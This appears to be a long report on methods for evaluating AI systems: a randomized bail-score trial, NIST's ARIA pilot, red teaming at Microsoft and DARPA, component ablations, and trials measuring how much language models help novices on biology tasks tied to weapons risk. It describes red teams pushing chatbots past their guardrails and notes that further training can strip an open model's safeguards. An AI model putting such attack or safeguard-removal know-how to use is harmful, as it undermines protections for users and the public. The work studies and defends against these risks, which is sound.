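A means that the algorithm recommends release, and each maximum is the larger of the two groups' shares. In the example, the range is 2 × (0.600 − 0.105 − 0.465) = 0.06 wide, or 60 mistakes per 1,000. The range is narrow if judges usually release the people whom the algorithm would release.

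### The judges' errors in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases. A quarter of these people were arrested again. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the score and 75.5% with it. The advice mostly changed which people received cash bail, as the share who received it was almost the same, 25.2% without the score and 25.6% with it.

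Shin's *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* gives the estimates behind the paper's charts. The table shows them as percentage-point changes, and its last column weights the two kinds of mistake equally.

| Comparison | Wrongful releases | Needless cash bail | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with score, against judge alone | +1.8 (−1.8 to +5.4) | +2.4 (−1.9 to +6.7) | +4.2 (−2.8 to +11.2) |
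| Algorithm alone, against judge alone | −4.0 to +2.0 | +6.7 to +12.7 | +2.7 to +14.7 |
| Algorithm alone, against judge with score | −5.8 to +0.2 | +4.2 to +10.2 | −1.6 to +10.4 |

The brackets in the first row are 95% confidence intervals, which reflect sampling error, the chance that an unusual sample distorted the result. The ranges in the other rows come from the hidden outcomes, and sampling error would widen them.

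The score did not detectably improve the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues call the estimates relatively precise and describe the error rate as unchanged, which is generous because the interval includes 11 more mistakes per 100 cases. The data make a large improvement unlikely, but they don't rule out substantial harm. Because the judge demanded bail about equally often with and without the score, each extra wrongful release comes with roughly one extra needless demand for bail.

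Following the algorithm alone would have resulted in needless bail more often than the judge's decisions did, and the difference was statistically significant. The algorithm recommended cash bail for 36% of people, compared with 25% for the judge. Its overall error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's among non-white defendants.

Whether the judge is better than the algorithm overall depends on w, which is how bad a needless bail is relative to a wrongful release. By the central estimates, the judge does better if w is at least 0.6. After allowing for sampling error, Ben-Michael and colleagues can be confident of this only if w is at least 1.78. Below that, the result is ambiguous, and the algorithm is not clearly better at any w from 0.01 to 100. Someone who thinks it's much worse to release a future offender than to demand bail from a harmless person therefore can't use these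 data to determine which is better.

The threshold also depends on the behaviour the court wants to prevent. A 2024 version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* puts it at 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crime. Only 5% of people had a new arrest for a violent crime, so if the court wants to prevent only violent crime, most of the algorithm's recommendations for cash bail were unnecessary.

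Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases where the score would help. The best simple rule was to show it only when the scores for missing court and a new arrest were fairly high and the violence flag was set. This would have reduced mistakes by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the score.

### Why an accurate score can add nothing

In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) reported the results of the whole trial after two years of follow-up. The score influenced judges' decisions. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, 45% got signature bonds when the judge saw the score, compared with 58% when the judge didn't. Most of the shift was to bail of $500 or less. But 28% of people in the group with the score had a new arrest, compared with 27% in the other group.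 That difference was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. The score's marginal uplift over the same court without it was close to zero.

A score can be accurate and still have no effect. If a score and a judge are each right about 80% of defendants, but about the same ones, the judge gains nothing from the score. The score helps only if it is right in cases where the judge would have been wrong, and the judge follows it in those cases. In Dane County, the score relied heavily on criminal records that the judge already had. Prosecutors complained to Greiner and colleagues that they were searching the same records as the staff who prepared the scores. Ben-Michael and colleagues also checked the cases in which the judge overrode the recommendation, and found no sign that the judge was good at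 recognising the recommendation's mistakes.

The Dane County score may not have been accurate. Griffin and colleagues found that people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones. However, they could check this only for people who had spent at least a day out of jail, so selective labels may have affected this result too. If the riskiest people with high scores stayed in jail, the score would look less accurate than it was.

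Griffin and colleagues' other tentative explanation is that bail itself made little difference. They estimated that only about 5% of people would misbehave with a signature bond but not with cash bail. If so, even perfect predictions could have reduced misconduct by only about five percentage points. Ben-Michael and colleagues' error rates don't reflect this, because they count cash bail as justified if the person would have been arrested again after a simple release, even if bail wouldn't have prevented it. The team's earlier paper, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), separates people whom bail would deter from those who would offend either way, but that requires stronger assumptions.

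### Weak points of the trial

The method for calculating the judge's errors assumes that the score affected people's behaviour only through the bail decision, which probably wasn't completely true. The judge could refer people to the county's pretrial office for supervision, usually without specifying how much. The office used the level that the formula recommended in cases with the score and made its own judgement in the others, so the score could also affect behaviour through supervision. Griffin and colleagues' comparison of outcomes includes this effect.

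A judge who sees the score in half of all hearings may learn to anticipate it in the other half, which would make the two groups more alike and hide some of the score's effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried to limit such spillovers by using only first arrests, and they cite earlier evidence consistent with no spillovers. But using only first arrests doesn't stop a judge from learning to anticipate the score.

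Dane County was also lenient before the trial, with 72% of arrested people receiving only signature bonds from 2012 to 2016. A score might prevent more needless bail in a county where judges routinely demand it, or do more harm where judges follow the score more closely. The trial also doesn't show how a more sophisticated model would have performed as an adviser, because the PSA is a simple formula.

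The county ended randomization before the results were published. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that from January 2020 the county would print the score for every eligible defendant in custody, so there was no longer a group without it for comparison. The interim report came out in August 2020, and the summary of the final report in January 2024.

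### Testing a language model on old cases

The method can evaluate any algorithm that produces a recommendation for each past case, including one that didn't exist during the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues used it to evaluate Llama 3, an open language model from Meta. They told the model to act as a judge in Dane County and to weigh the risk of unnecessary incarceration against the risks of missed court dates and new crimes. They gave it the same facts about each person that the PSA uses, and had it recommend either release or cash bail.

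Llama 3 would have set bail unnecessarily substantially more often than the judge did, for both men and women and for both white and non-white defendants. Their rates of wrongful release generally did not differ significantly. The comparison favored the judge, who could also read the affidavit and listen to the lawyers. A model with the full case file might do better.

Llama 3 is also far weaker than the models of late 2026. The trial data are public, so researchers could test a newer model on them without another trial. The same approach could work in medicine, for example when a doctor prescribes a drug and nobody learns how the patient would have done without it. But the old court cases can't show how a judge would respond to a newer model's advice. A language model can give reasons for its recommendation, and a judge may find a well-written argument harder to ignore than a score of 5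 out of 6. To measure that effect, a court would have to randomise the new advice.

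## NIST's ARIA pilot: one application tested by benchmark, red team and field trial

The Dane County trial took two and a half years, and its results apply to one score in one county. Evaluators who have to judge many AI products need a quicker method. In autumn 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods for industry and government, ran a pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. It put each application through a script of fixed prompts, a red team and a field test. The three tests often gave conflicting results for the same application, partly because NIST didn't ask the same questions in each.

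### The scenarios and the testers

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications, all chatbots, for three scenarios. In TV Spoilers, the application had to discuss a series without giving away the plot; in Meal Planner, respect the user's diet; and in Pathfinder, give accurate travel advice.

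These harmless tasks stand in for riskier ones. In the full report, NIST (2025) explains that a spoiler represents any information a system should withhold, such as personal data. An ignored food allergy represents failures of personalisation, such as harmful bias, and an invented landmark represents confident falsehoods. Using harmless tasks let members of the public take part safely, but a system that withholds spoilers might still leak medical records.

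Each scenario had guardrails, which were rules about what the application could and could not tell the user. An application violated them if it gave prohibited information or withheld permitted information, so a TV guide that answered no questions would fail.

In what it calls "model testing", NIST sent scripted prompts to the whole application, so the test didn't measure the capabilities of the model alone. The script had three prompts for the TV guide, five for the travel planner and eight for the meal planner, including a request for Fourth of July hamburgers suitable for someone with a nut allergy.

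The red teamers tried to make the applications violate their guardrails. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how the nonprofit Humane Intelligence recruited them. Any adult living in the United States could join, and 457 people enrolled. The organisers wanted people from many backgrounds because a developer's own team tends to look for harms the developer already has in mind.

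Field testers planned a meal or a trip of their own choosing, chatted for as long as they liked, and then filled in a questionnaire. It asked how likely they were to cook the recommended meal. The test ended there, so it couldn't record whether anyone fell ill.

Seven annotators then labelled 508 conversations. They gave 741 answers about whether the application had violated a guardrail, of which 185 were yes, 445 were no and 111 were undecided. NIST also had annotators give feedback and calibrate their judgements. Of the 267 calibrated answers, 49 (18%) were yes, compared with 29% of the yes-or-no answers in the uncalibrated set. Neither percentage is the rate that ordinary users would experience, because red teamers were trying to cause violations in some of the 508 conversations.

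### How NIST calculates the score

Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain how NIST combines the answers into its Contextual Robustness Index. They convert every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, on which higher means riskier, and summarise the answers to each question. They then average the annotators' questions and the testers' questions separately, except that they use the median for the field testers' questionnaire. The average of those two figures is the score for the red team or the field test. The scripted test has only annotators' answers. For the travel planner, the calculation is

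red team = (3.52 + 2.24) / 2 = 2.88

field test = (3.06 + 1.67) / 2 = 2.36

overall = max(0.72, 2.88, 2.36) = 2.88

where 0.72 is the score from the scripted test. Taking the maximum means that two good results can't hide a bad one, which is sensible for a measure of risk. It also means that a fluke in the smallest test can determine the overall score.

Greenberg and colleagues published scores for three of the applications, based on 196 annotated conversations and questionnaires from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. They warn against using the scores to rank the applications because they haven't estimated their uncertainty. Each application also had a different task, so the travel planner may have scored low because it was better software or because its task was easier.

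### Where the three tests disagreed

| Risk score | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted test | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red team | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field test | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Each application did worst on a different test. The travel planner looked almost free of risk until the red team tested it. The meal planner did badly on the scripted benchmark but fairly well in the field trial.

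Greenberg and colleagues suggest three explanations for the meal planner's results. The field testers may have missed problems that annotators would notice, the application may have handled isolated automated prompts poorly, or the script may not have resembled real use. The second explanation is plausible because two of the prompts begin "Actually, this is what I meant", which is hard to interpret without a record of the previous prompt. The first can't be the main explanation, because annotators also rated the field testers' conversations and gave them a score of 3.56, still far below 6.30. Greenberg and colleagues add that the high score comes from a small sample.

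NIST's scores don't use the same questions for every test, but annotators answered five questions about all three, on matters such as guardrail violations and outdated information. Averaging only those five gives a more consistent picture:

| Annotators' answers to the same five questions | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted test | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red team | 3.04 | 3.74 | 3.41 |
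| Field test | 2.13 | 2.88 | 2.84 |

The red team's conversations now score worse than the field testers' for all three applications, as expected, since red teamers deliberately look for problems. The script still gives the lowest score for two applications and by far the highest for the third. It had so few prompts that its scores didn't reliably predict the results of either of the other tests.

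The TV guide's poor result in the field test therefore came mostly from the field testers' answers. They gave it a risk score of 5.00 for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, but 0 for revealing spoilers. Annotators, however, found guardrail violations in these conversations. The testers and annotators could both be right, because the TV guide may have frustrated people by withholding information it was allowed to give. Viewers may also fail to recognise a spoiler for a series they haven't watched.

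The overall score also depends on whether the testers' scores are averaged by median or mean. The field testers' five scores for the TV guide have a median of 5.00 but a mean of 3.33. Using the mean would lower the field test's score from 4.29 to 3.46, and the red team's 3.55 would become the overall score.

All three applications had some of the same problems, including unnatural dialogue and superfluous information. But their scores for superfluous information were almost identical, at 4.69 for all three in red teaming and 7.41 or 7.42 in the field test. Such uniform scores may reflect the annotators or the scale as much as the applications.

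The pilot didn't measure marginal uplift. In an early overview of ARIA, NIST proposed field tests with several thousand people, some under control conditions. The published scores come from 19 field testers who all used an application, so nobody knows whether they would have got better advice from a cookbook or a search engine. NIST has said it didn't design ARIA for oversight or certification. It plans to write the annotators' and testers' questions together so they match, and to add estimates of uncertainty. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning evaluations of this kind.

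### What a red team's results establish

A successful attack shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. NIST asked its red teamers how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked. Suppose 10 out of 40 worked. That 25% describes the attacks this team chose, and testers tend to abandon approaches that fail and repeat ones that succeed. If one in 10,000 ordinary conversations resembled those attacks and failed at the same rate, such conversations would account for a failure in about one conversation in 40,000. Ordinary use could also produce many more failures of kinds the team never looked for.

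The rate in ordinary use matters most for accidents. For deliberate misuse, it's more useful to know how much time and skill an attack takes, because a determined attacker will look for the weak point and return to it.

A red team that finds nothing provides evidence of safety only to the extent that it would have found a flaw if there were one. Suppose evaluators initially think there is a 50% chance that an application has a serious flaw. If the team had an 80% chance of finding such a flaw and found nothing, the probability that one exists falls to

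(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 17%

If the team spent only an afternoon and had a 10% chance of finding the flaw, the probability that the flaw exists falls only to 47%. Readers can't tell the two cases apart unless the team reports how long it worked, who took part and which kinds of failure it looked for. The rule of three from the section on self-driving cars doesn't help, because it requires tests that sample ordinary use. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer et al., 2024) argues that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

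### Red teams at Microsoft and DARPA

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 80 operations that Microsoft's red team carried out on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. Some of the products were models, and others were systems that contain a model, such as assistants and apps. The team starts with a harm that could result from using a product and works backwards to how it could happen.

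Bullwinkel and colleagues found that testing a model alone can uncover weaknesses that don't affect the finished product and miss weaknesses in the product's filters and databases. In one of their five case studies, the fault in a video-processing application was an outdated piece of conventional software, which a better model would not have fixed. Microsoft replaced the software and isolated it from the network.

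Bullwinkel and colleagues also imitate ordinary users, since a product that causes harm when nobody is trying to cause it is probably worse than one that needs a deliberate attack. To look for gender bias in an image generator, they sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures. This repetition can give a failure rate for one prompt, but not for everything users might ask. They published lessons and case studies but no failure rates across the 100 products, so readers can't work out what share of the failures came from models.

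DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is trying to measure how attacks affect military vehicles that use AI. Its programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), covers first a self-driving ground vehicle and then a drone. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, told SIGNAL Media that testing had been "overly focused on the model" (*DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*). SABER measures the ground vehicle's average speed and the drone's success in completing its mission, with and without interference from a red team.

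Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, defines the red team's effectiveness R as

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C), where P = N / B

For the ground vehicle, B is speed without an attack and N is speed under attack. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, and the three weights θ add up to one. The programme plans four experiments with each vehicle over nine months, and R should be 20% above its starting value by the third.

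R can rise without the vehicle being in more danger. Suppose an attack halves the vehicle's speed, T and C are also 0.5, and the weights are equal. Then R is 2. If the red team learns to prepare the same attack in half the time, R rises to 2.4, which meets the 20% target even though the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. Bastian's slides also describe 1/R as a proxy for security risk, but by this formula 1/R falls as attacks become more damaging.

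The ratio P is more informative about the vehicle because it compares performance with and without the attack. To learn how much risk the AI adds, DARPA would also need to attack a comparable human-driven vehicle.

So far, DARPA has mainly published the programme's design. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. DARPA's web page for the programme, *SABER*, gives no results and describes the security risks of military AI systems in operation as "largely unknown".

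### Singapore's guidance on testing systems

*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, gives advice rather than test results. One of its examples shows how the same weakness can have different effects in different systems. A general-purpose model may invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot built on it may invent a refund policy, and an agent that can act on its own may pay out the wrong refund.

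The institute advises evaluators to use the system as its users would, with the same filters, memory and tools, but in isolation so that a test can't affect real customers. They should first list the topics and kinds of failure, then choose test cases from each. This would also show readers what was tested, which they need to know when a red team finds no problems. For agents, evaluators should compare what the system did with what it reported doing.

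Some failures are unacceptable however rarely they occur, and developers have to fix them and test again. For other failures, the institute suggests comparing the system with its previous version, with people doing the same job or with similar products. As in the port example, these baselines can lead to different conclusions. The institute acknowledges that results from different deployments are hard to compare.

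When a system does badly, the institute recommends reading its logs and testing its components to find out where the failure occurred. If private data leaked, for example, the developer needs to know whether it leaked while the system was using a tool or in the final answer, because the two problems need different fixes.

### Finding the component that failed

A red team usually sees only that the whole system failed. If a meal planner recommends a peanut sauce to someone with a nut allergy, the model may have failed to account for the allergy, or the application's memory may have dropped it before the model received the request. The recipe database could have had a wrong label, or a filter could have missed the word "peanut". If a dietitian reviews the recipes, the dietitian also missed the error.

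To find out, evaluators can repeat the test with one component removed or replaced and everything else unchanged. Researchers call this an ablation. Each version needs many runs because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Here are some invented results for 200 runs of each version:

| Version of the meal planner | Runs that recommended nuts |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 60 |
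| Different model | 54 |
| Hand-checked recipe database | 57 |
| Memory replaced by the full conversation | 8 |
| Filter removed | 90 |

The memory is the main problem. The filter stops about a third of the bad recipes but lets the other 60 through. The small differences for the model and the database could easily be due to chance.

The result of swapping a model depends on the replacement. A different model might also handle allergies badly, which would hide a fault in the original. Removing a component shows how the system performs without it, which may not be an option anyone is considering. ARIA's three tests are a little like an ablation of the user, because the application stayed the same while the user changed from a script to a red teamer to an ordinary person. But the aims, the prompts and some of the questions also changed, so the differences in score can't be attributed to the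 user alone.

The main cost is the number of runs. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each version needs about

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

runs, where p is the average failure rate of the two versions and d is the difference between them. To detect the effect of the memory, which cuts failures from 30% to 4%, about 33 runs of each version are enough. To confirm that a new model really cuts them from 30% to 27%, evaluators would need about 3,600 runs of each. Testing all five versions that thoroughly would take 18,000 conversations, compared with the 508 that NIST's annotators labelled. Evaluators could have another model grade the answers, but Singapore AISI warns that such graders can be inconsistent and may share the biases of the system they are judging.

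Repeated tests take more effort when a system includes physical equipment or people. Each test of a military vehicle requires another drive. To test the dietitian's part, evaluators would have to show the same recipes to new dietitians each time, because someone who has already seen the peanut mistake will look out for it. Failures that occur only when two components interact can require testing many more combinations, and even these tests may not show how much each component contributed to the failure, as the later section on military planning explains.

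Outside evaluators often can't do an ablation. NIST could send prompts to the ARIA applications and read the replies, but it couldn't swap the parts inside them. Singapore AISI expects most evaluators to have the same kind of access. These evaluators would need the supplier to provide altered versions, or at least logs. Starting with logs takes less work, because they may show that the allergy never reached the model, in which case evaluators can run the ablation on the memory alone.

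Even a well-run ablation explains only the failures in the conversations that evaluators repeat. If those conversations come from a red team that concentrated on making the application forget things, the memory will look like the main cause of failure, even if wrong labels in the database harm ordinary users more often. To decide which repair would prevent the most harm in practice, the developer would have to repeat the ablation on a random sample of ordinary conversations.

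## Biology trials: how much a language model adds to what novices can do

NIST's pilot had no group of people working without AI, so it couldn't measure marginal uplift. Recent biology trials do include such a group. Researchers ran them out of fear that a language model could help someone with little training make a biological weapon. That person would still have to obtain materials and carry out the practical work, so the system to test consists of the person, the model, a laboratory and whatever else the person can look up. Researchers want to know whether the model lets this person complete a chain of steps they couldn't complete without it.

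AI companies consider how much a model helps novices in their safety frameworks, the policies that link a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report released with the model, Anthropic sets a threshold at models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic had already tightened its safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It described this as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would give such help.

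Few developers had tested this on people at that time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven companies, Anthropic, with such a trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards.

### One trial in a laboratory and one at a computer

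Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. They worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. All of them had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks.

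The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). These successes are too few to show much about the models' effect, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. If AI had really raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, their trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the difference.

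Other results favoured the group with AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached that stage. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. This pooled analysis suggests a modest benefit, but it is weaker evidence than the main outcome because they decided on it after the trial.

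A trial by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of questions and programming tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. The comparison group again had the internet without AI, while the other novices could use several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

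Access to the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Expert scores were available for four of the tests, and on three of those, novices with AI did better than experts who had only the internet.

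Some of these comparisons used a small sample. Ten people answered the questions in six of the eight sets, alternating between working with and without AI. A few participants found some of the questions published online.

The models made no detectable difference on one long design task, where the average score was 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without. The organisers had given everyone the key research paper, so there was less for a model to add. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes this result less reliable.

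### Why gains on paper may not carry over to the laboratory

Both trials used models from mid-2025, so the difference in their results can't be due to one trial using newer models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. In the computer trial, a participant could submit a model's answer as the finished product. In the laboratory trial, participants had to carry out the model's instructions by hand and notice when something went wrong. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in words.

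Novices may also struggle to get good answers or recognise bad ones. On one of the more technical laboratory tasks, the models often gave wrong information, and participants with AI requested the correct materials no more often than those without it. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photo for a model to examine. But participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped.

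Even when the task involved no practical work, novices using models did worse than models working alone. On a molecular biology test in the computer trial, the novices scored 25% and the models scored 49%. Testing the models alone would have overstated what these novices could do with them.

A large gain on one step of a project can make little difference to the chance of completing the whole project. For example, a novice might have to complete five steps to succeed, and a model might raise the chance of writing a good plan from 20% to 80% without affecting the other four steps.

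| Step | Other steps hard | Other steps easy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write a plan, without the model | 20% | 20% |
| 1. Write a plan, with the model | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Obtain materials | 50% | 95% |
| 3. First stage of practical work | 10% | 95% |
| 4. Second stage of practical work | 20% | 95% |
| 5. Final check | 50% | 95% |
| All five steps, without the model | 0.1% | 16% |
| All five steps, with the model | 0.4% | 65% |

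If the steps are independent, the change in overall success is

change in step 1 × chance of completing steps 2 to 5

This is 0.3 percentage points (0.6 × 0.005) with hard steps and 49 points (0.6 × 0.81) with easy ones. SaferAI's cybercrime models also multiply the chances of success at each stage of an attack.

The model quadruples the success rate in both columns, so the ratio alone doesn't show whether success is rare or likely. The increase from 0.1% to 0.4% would be hard to detect in a trial of 153 people, but it still matters if many people try. Among 10,000 attempts, it would mean 40 successes instead of 10.

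The steps may not be independent, though. Suppose only five novices in 1,000 can complete steps 2 to 5, and these five are skilled enough to write a good plan unaided. Then five people succeed with or without the model. The model still quadruples the share of novices with a good plan, but everyone it helps fails at a later step.

The other steps could become easier without any change in the model, for example if automated laboratories took over some of the practical work. They are also easier for people who already have laboratory skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques, so their trial can't show how much AI would help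 more experienced people.

### Developers' results in 2026

Anthropic has tested newer models with people who have more training. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a trial in which biologists with PhDs, but no weapons expertise, had 16 hours to write a plan for a difficult virology procedure. Graders looked for 18 possible errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

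The plans written by the twelve people who used Mythos Preview had 4.3 fatal errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the ten people who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. But even the best plan had two fatal errors, so every plan would have failed. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 fatal errors in five attempts without a person.

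The average number of errors can fall a long way before anyone succeeds. If the 18 errors were independent and equally likely, which is unrealistic, the chance of a flawless plan at an average of 6.6 errors would be (1 − 6.6/18)¹⁸, or about 0.03%. It would be 0.7% at 4.3 errors and 15% at 1.8, the level that Anthropic would consider notable. Another fall as large as the one between these two models, to 2.0 errors, would raise the share of flawless plans from under 1% to about 12%. Anthropic also stresses that even a perfect written plan would be hard to carry out.

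For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied heavily on experts' ratings of how much the model helped them. The biologists' median rating was 2 out of 4, which meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. In a separate exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, seven of nine participants thought they couldn't have completed the task without the model. Nobody attempted that exercise without the model, so their opinion wasn't tested.

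Reviewers also noticed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, which fits the results from the two novice trials. Anthropic concluded that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes its threshold for helping people with basic training. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as if it does and restricts access accordingly.

### How much uplift counts as "material"

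Without a defined threshold, a company can't decide whether a model has crossed it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues reviewed twelve companies' policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) and scored every company below 25% on how well it defined the amount of risk it would accept. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe", with no measurable conditions.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, tried to fill this gap in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. They point out that safety frameworks generally ask about "material" uplift, but that studies choose different participants, threats and scoring rules, so their results are hard to compare. Their framework, published in July 2026, requires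 evaluators to settle these choices in advance. For biology, they chose the following rules:

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who takes part? | People who have completed at least one relevant college course but no degree in the field |
| What is the threat? | A plan that covers the main stages of an attack intended to cause at least 100 casualties |
| What is the baseline? | An ordinary internet search, without the model |
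| Who grades the plans? | At least two technical and two operational experts, who don't know which plans involved the model |
| What is material uplift? | A statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scoring range on any measure, both for people starting a plan and for people revising one |

Gupta and colleagues tried this on an unreleased model with 527 participants. One group worked only with the model, another worked only without it, and a third wrote a plan without it and revised the plan with it the next day. They found material uplift for radiological weapons but not for the other three kinds. Amazon then added safeguards, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

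The biology result is reassuring about written plans, but the study's rules for what counts as uplift make it hard to establish. A model that helps people start a plan but can't improve an existing one doesn't count. The researchers also used a stricter significance test because they compared many measures, which reduces false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss.

The 10% rule can also miss a large relative increase in risk when success is unlikely. For a probability, the rule requires an increase of ten percentage points. In the biology part of the trial, the experts' lowest average estimate of the chance that a plan written with the model would cause mass casualties was 2.6%. If the chance without the model had been 0.5%, the model would have made success about five times as likely, but that wouldn't have counted as material uplift under the rule. A rule for rare disasters should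 also consider the relative increase, the number of people who might try and the harm if one of them succeeds.

Nobody carried out the plans. The Swedish breast screening trial could follow women until doctors diagnosed a cancer, but biology trials have to stop at a plan or a safer substitute for the real task. Experts therefore have to estimate the chance of success, and their estimates may be poor. The experts Hong and colleagues surveyed before the laboratory trial expected 12% of participants to complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it.

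### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

In 2024, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed a framework for judging the marginal risk of open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. Under the framework, analysts should identify a specific threat, establish the risk and defences that exist without open models, and then look for evidence of what such models add. They should also consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and state their assumptions. A chatbot that repeats dangerous information from a library book would not, by itself, be evidence of marginal risk.

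Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese open-model developer Z.AI, take a similar approach in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They write that an open model adds little risk if it only offers capabilities people can already get cheaply elsewhere, but that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such alternatives.

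Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how much a model's added risk depends on what it is compared with. When the company released its open model Beam in November 2026, it rated the biological risk as "Limited", meaning no material increase compared with similar open models. Beam scored 61% on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Beam's lead, in percentage points |
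|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, another open model | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Expert biologists | 31% | 30 |
| Novices with the internet but no AI, on an earlier version of the test | 10% | 51 |

The novices' score comes from the trial by Zhang and colleagues. The table compares each baseline with Beam working alone, so it doesn't show how well a person using Beam would do. But it does show that Beam could far exceed what people could do before such models existed and still add almost nothing to what other open models offer.

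A closed model with the same score is not an equivalent alternative to an open one either, because its developer can monitor users, block requests and withdraw the model, while nobody can recall downloaded weights. Tse and colleagues note that a little further training can remove an open model's safeguards, so they recommend testing what a skilled attacker could get out of the weights and treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

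The strongest objection to marginal risk is the one that the port's software updates illustrated: each new model becomes part of the next one's baseline. Suppose novices succeed at a task 5% of the time without AI, and each new model increases their success rate by a tenth, so the first raises it to 5.5%. After n models the rate is

5% × 1.1ⁿ

and after thirteen it is about 17%, roughly the total increase in the computer trial.

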